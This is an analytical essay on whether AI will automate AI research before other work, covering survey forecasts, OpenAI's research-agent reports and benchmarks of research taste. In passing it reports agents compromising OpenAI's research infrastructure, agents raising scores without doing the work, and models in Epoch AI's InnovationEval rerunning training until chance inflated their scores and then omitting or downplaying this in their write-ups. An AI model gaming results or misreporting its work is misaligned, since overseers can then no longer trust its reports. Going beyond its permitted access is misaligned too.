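Comparisons within a single block of questions are safer, because the wording stays the same. In the 2016 block on jobs, AI researcher came long after truck driver, salesperson and surgeon in every region. In 2023 respondents also dated 39 particular tasks, and expected only six of them to take more than ten years:

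- Work out the equations that govern a virtual world after spending time in it (12 years).
- Replicate a good machine-learning paper (12 years).
- Install the electrical wiring in a new home (17 years).
- Research and write a good machine-learning paper (19 years).
- Prove theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish (22 years).
- Solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (27 years).

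Five of the six are kinds of research. Two of those five come 12 years before the 2047 date for every task, but writing a good machine-learning paper comes only five years before it, and proving publishable theorems only two. Solving a famous open problem comes later, in 2050. The 2050 date doesn't strictly contradict the 2047 one, because human mathematicians have also failed to solve most of these problems, so a machine could be better than people at every task and still not solve one.

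Answers about which jobs respondents expected to be automated last support the same conclusion. Grace and colleagues used O*NET categories to sort the occupations that respondents wrote in. Computer and mathematical jobs were named most often, with 91 answers, followed by the life, physical and social sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39). Building and repair work wasn't in the top five, although the most obvious reason to expect science to be automated before all other work is that manual trades might be harder to automate.

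In 2016 and 2023, AI researchers fairly consistently expected research to be among the last things machines would master. This gives some support to sceptics of "science first", but the respondents may not be good judges of other people's work. They know how experiments go wrong, but probably know much less about what makes roofing hard. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that respondents skipped the question about automating AI researchers more often than any other, though 90% still answered it.

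The surveys also gave respondents little opportunity to express the opposite view, that AI could automate research before most other work. AI Impacts asked about the argument that AI doing nearly all research and development could make technology advance more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But respondents had to suppose that machines could already do every task, so anyone who expected the acceleration to start earlier, with AI that could do research but not much else, could not say so.

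AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. The AI Impacts blog had listed no results by January 2026, and Sarma and colleagues still used the 2023 figures in April 2026. The newest published answers in the series therefore date from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the old answers, combining those about tasks and occupations into one estimate, partly because people had quoted the earlier date far more often than the later one. This is a sensible way to get a single date for human-level AI, but it can't reliably show whether science will be automated before or after that, because the combined date falls between two answers that contradict each other.

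### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others every month. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when the panel expected AGI to arrive, based on a survey in April and May 2026.

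The definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation. In each one, a publicly sold AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human's cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

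That condition is easy to lose when people quote the date. For someone who held both median views,

chance of AGI by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

The median expert also gave 2065 as the year by which the chance would be 75%, again assuming AGI came this century. Multiplying by 0.80 gives a 60% chance without that assumption. So someone with these median views would put the chance at 50% by some year between 2050 and 2065.

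This definition is better than most for judging which will come first, because it clearly includes research jobs and excludes house wiring. But AI can meet it while failing at 10% of the tasks in each job. For a mathematician or AI researcher, those tasks could include choosing what to work on, so the panel could agree that AGI exists while research still depends on human taste.

Another weakness is that the question is about what other panelists will think. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised an earlier question of this sort. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, and it reported the average answer, 23%, as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. These are different quantities, because a forecaster could be certain that progress will be moderate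 and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The AGI question is less vulnerable, since forecasters give the probability that a majority will agree, but their answers still depend on what they expect panelists to think about AI as well as on what they expect of AI itself.

Neither question deals with automated research on its own. A pilot study by the institute and METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, came closer. Shortly after the release of GPT-5, they asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. Progress would count as having tripled if "effective compute", a measure that treats better algorithms as extra computing power, grew as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

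The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI was outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. With eight experts, the median can depend on one or two people, so this difference between the groups may be due to chance. Supposing that AI beat people at day-long research tasks made little difference to either group's forecast, since many already expected that by 2027.

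The written reasons are more relevant to the question of order. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration of research would imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split. But an expert could assume this for two opposite reasons. Perhaps only AGI could speed up research that much, in which case general AI comes first or at the same time. Or narrower research systems might cause the speedup and soon produce AGI, as in Drexler's model.

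### Forecasts from closer to the AI companies

People who follow AI most closely tend to give much earlier dates. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited forecasts for 2025 through its newsletter and social media, and 421 people responded. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually five years or less, according to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the answers. Half of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030.

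It isn't entirely clear what the respondents expected, because two groups involved in the survey describe the milestone differently. Epoch AI describes it as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, apparently including physical tasks. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from AI Futures Project, describes it as AI that is better than people at every *cognitive* task. Laboratory science could be automated after the cognitive milestone but before the one that includes physical tasks.

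The AI Futures Project also makes its own forecasts, including one for AI research. Its milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest of the group, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now thought it likely in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They changed their minds after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

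Even that milestone might fall short of automated AI research. A company could prefer an all-AI staff to an all-human one and still do best with a mixed staff, if a few people were better than the AIs at picking experiments.

Anthropic surveyed its own staff and the American public (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

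More of the staff expect AI to make the discovery than expect it to take over most of their own jobs. This doesn't imply that they expect science to be automated first, because making one great discovery requires much less than doing all the work of a field. AI could make it with people choosing the problem and checking the result. Staff at an AI company have also seen more of the technology than most people, and have more reason to believe in it.

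The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested training one only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity. By that definition, AGI can't come before AI can do brilliant theoretical physics. Digg reported in November that Shane Legg, another founder, saw a 65% chance of reaching "minimal AGI", a lower bar, before 2028.

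Here are the main forecasts together:

| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Legg, November 2026 | A typical person's cognitive tasks | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognition | 2028 or 2029 |
| Anthropic staff, 2026 | Able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
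| AI Digest's forecasters, for 2025 | Every task, or every cognitive task | Half expect it by 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most non-physical professional work | 2050, if it happens this century |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |

The order of dates in the table mostly reflects who made each forecast. The early dates come from people who expect nearly everything soon, and the late dates come from broader groups, some of whom answered three years earlier. The rows therefore seem to show AI research being automated in 2027 and general AI arriving decades later. Choosing different rows reverses the order. Legg's minimal AGI could arrive before 2028, and the Nobel-level discovery might not arrive until 2030.

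To learn from a survey which milestone experts expect first, researchers would have to ask the same people about both milestones in the same words. It would be even better to ask directly which will come first and by how long.

### How the forecasts have held up

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, though experts did too. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. What they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

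In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. One reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the score is a noisy measure.

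Something similar happened in 2026 with software tasks, which METR measures by how long they take human experts. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April, the best AI could do tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

AI Digest's forecasters did better on tests. These were their predictions for the end of 2025:

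| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional cybersecurity puzzles | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The AI Futures Project remarks that, taken naively, this would put human-level AI roughly on track for 2030, the forecasters' median date, but that reading is too generous. People who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the scores about as well as people who expected it sooner, so we can't use the accuracy of their predictions to decide whose date to trust. As Epoch AI notes, the machine-learning problems are also much tidier than real AI research, and doing well on them doesn't mean AI can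 automate that research.

If every milestone arrives ten years earlier than forecasters expect, the milestones still arrive in the expected order. That order could be wrong if forecasters misjudge some skills more than others. Recent evidence on the accuracy of forecasts comes mostly from coding, mathematics and other work that a computer can score, with hardly any on research taste or skilled manual work.

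The 2023 respondents seem to have put one pair of tasks in the wrong order, though. They expected AI to wire new houses in 2040 and solve a famous open problem in mathematics in 2050. In 2025, a quarter of the institute's experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. The survey had asked for a solution with no human help, so this proof may not meet its exact terms. But AI has met the mathematical milestone, or very nearly, while *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* still lists ordinary household chores among the things people do better than robots.

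## OpenAI's automated research intern

Some people expect AI to take over AI research early because AI companies want to speed up their own research, have detailed records of how their researchers work, and can check many of the results by computer. OpenAI is a good test of this argument because it set dates in October 2025 for automating its own research and has since published two detailed accounts of its progress.

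### Why AI companies might automate their own research first

An AI company can use its own models to speed up its research. If OpenAI builds a better agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself), its researchers can use the agent immediately to finish the next model sooner, then use that model to build the one after. They don't need a licence or an outside buyer, and they can use models that the company hasn't released. Mink argues in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that this early access, combined with large budgets for running the models, could put the leading companies further ahead.

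The budgets are large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) put the median researcher's use of agents at more than $600 a day by mid-August, and use at the 90th percentile at more than $7,000. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) gives a median of $2,400 a day for October. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that top researchers ran up bills of $23,000 a day. The medians use the prices that outside customers pay, so running the agents presumably costs OpenAI less. Still, few employers would buy each employee $2,400 of software a day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent to a hypothetical question would have given up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents.

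However, OpenAI presumably wants good research judgement at least as much as good code, so its motives can't explain why agents would acquire one before the other.

Misbehaving agents also disrupt OpenAI's own work. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, then its latest model, because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. But increased use of other models made up for about 85% of the fall, apparently because researchers moved the computing power to them.

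AI companies also have plenty of data on the work, while jobs such as roofing and negotiating leave no comparable records. Language models learn from an enormous amount of public code, and a company can add its own code, records of past experiments and logs of researchers' sessions with agents. Such a log can contain the request, each step the agent took, the error messages and the researcher's corrections.

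These records contain fewer examples of decisions that depend on research taste. A researcher might fix hundreds of bugs in a year but take part in only two or three decisions about what goes into the next large model. The logs also cover only the experiments that somebody ran. If a team dropped five ideas over lunch, there may be no record of why, and nobody will know whether any of them would have worked.

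The ability to check results matters because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Software is easy to score because a program either passes its tests or fails them. AI research also has scores that a computer can calculate by itself, such as how well a newly trained model predicts text it hasn't seen. Few tasks in law or management have such a score.

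However, a score is only cheap if it arrives quickly. Suppose a model needs 10,000 scored attempts to learn a skill, and the company can run 100 attempts at a time. One skill has a test that takes ten seconds, and the other has a test that takes a week, because the company has to train a new model to see whether the idea worked:

10,000 × 10 seconds / 100 ≈ 17 minutes

10,000 × 1 week / 100 = 100 weeks

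Researchers shorten the wait by trying ideas on small models first, but an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. Agents can also learn to raise the score without doing the work properly, and some research has no good score. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) suggests that AI may speed up safety research less than other AI research because safety is harder to measure. For example, if a model can hide its misbehaviour, a better test result could mean that it has become safer or that it has become better at hiding.

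All three advantages are real, but the second and third apply mostly to short tasks with clear outcomes. If those two drive automation, agents should take over coding and debugging well before they take over choosing what to study.

### The intern and the researcher

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In its September report, OpenAI said that it had reached the first target by its own measurements and was making strong progress towards the second.

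OpenAI used "intern" to mean AI that does "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take an experienced person several days. The researcher would work under human supervision to advance deep learning, the technology behind modern AI, and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

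The important difference between the two targets is who chooses the question. An intern works on a task that someone else has defined, so a system can be an excellent intern without any research taste. OpenAI could therefore reach the first target on time and still be far from the second.

The definition of the intern also doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. A system that finished only one in five three-day tasks would arguably qualify.

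Even the 2028 target may fall short of automated science, depending on what "supervision" means. If it means only that somebody can stop the system, the system could still do all the research, but not if a person has to approve each new direction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants people to remain part of the process. According to Kahn, he considers keeping them involved, rather than building the system, the core challenge of automating AI research. OpenAI might then have AI that could do all of the company's research but choose not to let it.

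### Agent hours and discoveries

The September report's most quoted figure is that, by mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less total time than humans worked. In October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI, and more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four concurrent agents.

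*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that this figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they found or how much the models improved, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was doing research three or four times as fast. If a researcher sets four agents to work on the same bug and keeps one of the four fixes, the company has used four times as much agent time for one fix. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast, they could do the same work in half the time, and the figure would fall.

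The average also doesn't show how unevenly people use agents. In August a researcher at the 90th percentile spent more than ten times as much on agents as the median researcher, so a fairly small group may account for most of the agent hours. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

Counting experiments measures discovery better than counting hours does, but still not very well. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. But the company acknowledges that its computing power had also grown significantly, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

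The later figures look quite different. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a LessWrong post about OpenAI's November charts, Grendel1209 (2026) points out that researchers' use of agents had grown about tenfold since July and code per person about eightfold, but experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

One possible reason is a shortage of computing power. An agent could write a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but each needs chips to run on. Another is that people couldn't choose worthwhile experiments or check the results any faster than before. Researchers with good agents may also have run better experiments instead of more of them. The count doesn't show which explanation is right. This matters because a shortage of chips, like slow-growing cells in a laboratory, would limit the speed of research without making it harder to automate.

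### How often the agents succeed

Success rates are a better measure of what AI can do. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI system to review researchers' sessions with agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the latest six months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

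Simply counting interventions gives the same weight to a reminder of where a file is and a crucial remark that the agent has misunderstood the experiment. OpenAI's exclusion of tasks with uncertain outcomes may matter more, because open-ended research probably includes many of them. If an agent suggests a new direction that might produce results next year, nobody can judge this week whether the session succeeded. The published rates are therefore most informative about the well-defined work that an intern would do.

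On 18 November came a second report with the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), this time subtitled *The jagged frontier*. The Rundown AI gives these estimates from it for the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

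That is a lot of progress in seven months, and performance on the longer tasks improved faster in relative terms. But a month after OpenAI announced its intern, agents still needed help with, or failed at, about two thirds of the tasks that would fill most of a working day.

The mix of tasks also changed over those months, so part of the improvement may come from people learning what to delegate. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks, and never get any better at either. If monitoring makes up 10% of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate is

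0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 20% = 24%

If monitoring later makes up 65%, the rate is

0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 20% = 46%

The overall rate has nearly doubled although the agents haven't changed. The bias can also go the other way, because researchers may trust better agents with harder tasks, which would make the improvement look smaller than it is. OpenAI released much stronger models during this period, so the change in tasks probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

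Real work seems to be much harder for agents than the tests that forecasters rely on. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's figures with estimates based on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the estimated task length was 33 times what agents managed inside OpenAI.

### Better measures of automation

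Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, propose 14 ways of measuring how far AI research has been automated and what the effects are. They think the measures work best together because each has a weakness. They also note that most existing tests cover software engineering, while few cover generating research ideas or choosing between them.

Several of their proposals would help to show whether AI is replacing researchers or only giving them more tools:

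- **How researchers spend their time.** If agents take over the coding, researchers should spend more of the day choosing experiments and checking results. If the hours spent on choosing then fall as well, agents may be taking over some of the judgement.
- **How many researchers a company employs.** A company that no longer needs researchers could employ fewer of them, although it might keep them and attempt more projects.
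- **The share of research spending that goes to capital.** This should rise when a company uses chips in place of people. It also rises when a company simply trains bigger models.
- **The use of AI in high-stakes decisions.** This is the most direct evidence on taste, provided that companies record who really made the decision. A manager who approves every recommendation from an AI is still, on paper, the one deciding.

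Chan and colleagues also propose randomised trials that compare people with AI, which could separate the effect of the agents from that of more computing power. Such trials take far more effort than a staff survey. Outsiders can estimate some of the other measures, such as the number of researchers, from public information, but only the companies can see who makes which decisions.

OpenAI has begun to publish a little of this. Its November report has sections on the cost of agents compared with human labour and on how researchers divide their time. These measures are more useful than agent hours, though OpenAI chooses what to release about its own progress.

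### The six phases of AI research

To see more clearly which work the agents do, OpenAI sorted their output using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks. Existing lists of occupational tasks were too vague. The nearest occupation in O*NET, the American survey, includes "solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to automate one part much earlier than the other. It took particular care over tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to use a training method on a larger scale.

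The tasks fall into six phases. The last column of the table is a rough judgement based on both OpenAI reports and the coverage of them.

| Phase | Work | AI's part at OpenAI in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Very small |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Small but growing |
| Build | Code and datasets | Large, with weak spots |
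| Run | Training runs, tests, hardware, serving models to users | Large for monitoring |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, outside research | Growing, but people judge what matters |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, progress, decisions | Growing |

In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August OpenAI was using them more for every kind of work, and notably more for technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of their output.

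OpenAI measured that share in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This probably understates the importance of planning, because a program can run to thousands of lines, while a decision like "stop this project and double the other one" takes a single sentence. Agents could therefore have influenced planning a lot without writing much about it. But OpenAI also reported that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so the small share probably isn't just a result of counting tokens.

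There is good evidence that agents have taken over much of the troubleshooting. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. This is more convincing than a count of agent hours because it concerns work that people mostly no longer have to do.

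Agents are also good at monitoring. Udinmwen reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs. This work can be tricky. Chan and colleagues describe people watching large runs using rules of thumb and stepping in as problems appear. But it fits the argument for early automation very well, because companies do a lot of training, the runs produce measurements continuously, and a failed run wastes expensive computing power.

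By the same argument, agents should be good at writing inference code, which runs a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. OpenAI has strong financial reasons to make inference cheaper. It has plenty of code for models to learn from, and a computer can measure how fast the new code is and whether the model's answers are still right. Yet according to Udinmwen, agents failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks. Motive, data and quick checks evidently aren't enough. Some engineering is hard, perhaps because a change in one part of a large system can break several others. The failure rate could drop quickly with the next few models, but for now AI research needs people for difficult engineering as well as for taste.

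This only modestly supports the claim that AI will take over AI research before other work. Software companies everywhere pay people to write code, monitor systems and fix faults, so agents that do these things for OpenAI could presumably do them for a bank. OpenAI did find that its researchers' use of agents was growing faster than its other teams' use. That fits the idea that AI companies automate their own research first, but researchers could use agents heavily and still make all the important choices themselves.

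By autumn 2026, AI had taken over much of the troubleshooting, monitoring and routine coding at OpenAI, usually with a person supervising. It hadn't taken over choosing problems or deciding which results deserved more computing power. The evidence on whether AI can come up with research ideas is mixed. The Rundown AI reports that researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained of poor research judgement and "AI slop". The interviewees also credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* also answers its question with a no, based on early evidence from a test of innovation. But for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, the interviewees said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their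 advantage in ideas.

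## Tests of research judgement

OpenAI's staff disagree about how long people will keep their advantage over AI in research taste, and opinions from one company can't settle the question. The answer matters because if taste is the last skill AI acquires, automated science will come no earlier than AI that can do everything else. Since late 2025, several groups have tried to measure taste directly, nearly always in AI research, where an AI can run the experiments it chooses.

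### Why taste might come last

*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides research taste into strategic and tactical taste. Strategic taste is choosing which problem to work on, which takes deep knowledge of a field and a sense of which problems matter. Tactical taste is deciding how to approach the problem, which includes designing experiments that can distinguish between hypotheses and interpreting ambiguous results. A scientist can have one without the other, and many have run excellent experiments on unimportant questions.

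Researchers also usually learn within hours or weeks that they chose a bad experiment, but it can take them years to learn that they chose a bad problem. Sometimes nobody ever notices the mistake, because nobody worked on the better problem.

Such slow and scarce feedback is the main reason to expect AI to develop research taste late. Learning from papers only partly makes up for it, because journals mostly publish what worked and seldom the ideas that looked just as promising but led nowhere. The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

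The opposing view is that taste is pattern recognition learned from many experiments. A senior researcher's hunch that an idea won't work on a larger scale may come from having watched fifty similar ideas fail. If so, machines could get far more of that experience than any person. A company could run tens of thousands of small experiments and train a model to predict each result. It could also train the model on every textbook and every interview with an expert.

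*Research is exploration*, an essay on how taste accumulates, describes the benefit of all that reading as a limited, one-time boost, though it leaves open how limited. Taste goes out of date as a field moves on, so a machine would have to keep seeing new experiments to stay current, just as people do. Running more experiments at once also doesn't help much with strategic taste, because the results of a strategic choice can take ten years to appear, and a thousand copies of a model can't shorten that wait. The copies can only learn from choices that people made long ago.

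### Ranking ideas

The easiest test to run uses research ideas whose outcomes are already known. For TastyBench, Mahajan and colleagues took 38 papers from early 2024 about using reinforcement learning to make language models reason better. They ranked the papers by how quickly they gained citations in their first 15 months. Then they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 short descriptions of two papers at a time and asked which project was better.

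All three models were about equally bad at predicting the ranking, however the researchers worded the question, and longer summaries of the methods hardly helped. Gemini did better when it could read each paper's whole introduction and methods section, which often reveal how the work turned out. Its ranking then had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one (1 would be a perfect match). But the test was hard because every paper had at least 20 citations, so the models had to distinguish successful papers from more successful ones.

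Training on such comparisons seems to help. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on 700,000 pairs of papers, similar to the citation-trained judge that Karnofsky had suggested. It outperformed GPT-5.2 at judging which research would have more impact. A companion model proposes ideas with higher predicted impact, but this doesn't show that the ideas would lead to discoveries. The judge's performance supports the pattern-learning view, at least for the kind of taste that citations measure.

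At Anthropic, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used expert opinion instead of citations. Their test, called TASTE, contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. They looked for pairs on which experienced safety researchers tended to agree, and estimate that a human researcher would match the preferred answer 77% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, so a model that matched the preferred answer 60% of the time, for example, would have covered

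(60 − 50) / (77 − 50) ≈ 37%

of the distance from guessing to a human expert. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the experts themselves could be wrong about which were better.

Proposing ideas is harder than ranking them. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched people on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This suggests that a model can identify topics that are about to become popular without being able to work out how to approach them. The scoring is rather conservative, though, since a brilliant proposal that no human thought of would get a low mark.

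Models look better at smaller choices, such as picking the next step in a project. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes a comparison Anthropic made using real research sessions. Claude Opus 4.7's proposed next step beat the human researcher's in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's did so in 60%. This comparison also judged only proposals, and a step that looks clever can still fail when tried.

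### Choosing the next experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, avoid that problem by running the experiments. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data, fine-tuning models and making models resist hostile prompts. They keep these tasks secret so that no model can learn the answers, but they published a similar one that isn't part of the test. The published task starts with about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, full of spam and navigation menus. The researcher has to select 500 million tokens to train a small model to predict good text in all nine languages. The raw text includes 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu, but each language counts equally, so the researcher must also decide how many times to repeat the Zulu pages.

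Jaffe and Sherburn separate taste from coding skill by not letting the model under test write any code. The model describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, programs it, runs it on a single chip and writes a report. The model reads the report and chooses the next experiment. This repeats until the model has used 40 hours of chip time or five days have passed.

They also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to study the relevant literature first. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and the same limits but no AI help in choosing experiments. The best human attempt at each task set the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then calculated

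compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the model needed for the same score

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and a model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, averaged 2.3. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks. Its runs cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

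The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 15 months throughout. So the recent acceleration is mostly in how few experiments a model needs to reach a good result, and much less in how good the result is.

AI's tactical taste improved within a few years from almost nothing (GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03) to above the level of good human researchers, while robots still lag behind people at household chores. This is the best evidence so far against the claim that taste will be the last ability AI acquires, and it is based on outcomes rather than opinions.

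Claude Fable 5.1 still lacked some of that tactical skill. In the strongest human attempts, people first repeated a run to see how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude rarely repeated runs. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the pattern-learning view more directly by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. A simple baseline is to guess that each score will equal the previous one. The best models had closed about half the gap between this baseline's accuracy and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would not close 90% of the gap until around October 2030, so they seem to choose experiments well without being especially good at predicting the results.

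More thinking may make up for some of this. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the uncertainty range includes no improvement.

They also looked for original ideas. They sorted 540 of the models' final submissions into tuned versions of a known recipe, new combinations of known parts, combinations with a substantially altered part, and inventions containing something that isn't in the literature. They found no inventions there or among about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. This is limited evidence that the models lack originality, because the human experts invented nothing either. The experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% combined and 8% altered. Perhaps 40 hours on one chip is too little for invention, or the tasks reward known tricks so well that invention isn't needed.

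### Inventing a method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, the test behind Owen's early "no" on automated AI research, leaves more room for invention. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 chip hours and no internet access, and asked each for a new technique for improving a trained language model. It judged the results against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method.

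On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain over a strong existing technique. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the two methods at similar training times. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

Both models then inflated their results by rerunning almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Their notes show they knew the gain would be false. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Whether this was cheating or confusion, a person had to check everything, but automated science has to judge its results without people.

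A shortage of ideas doesn't fully explain the failure. Fable 5 still fell short when Epoch AI gave it the human paper. Fable 5.1, a newer model that had probably seen the paper in training, started to build the human method but abandoned it after several bad results. It misjudged a good idea, which is a failure of tactical taste.

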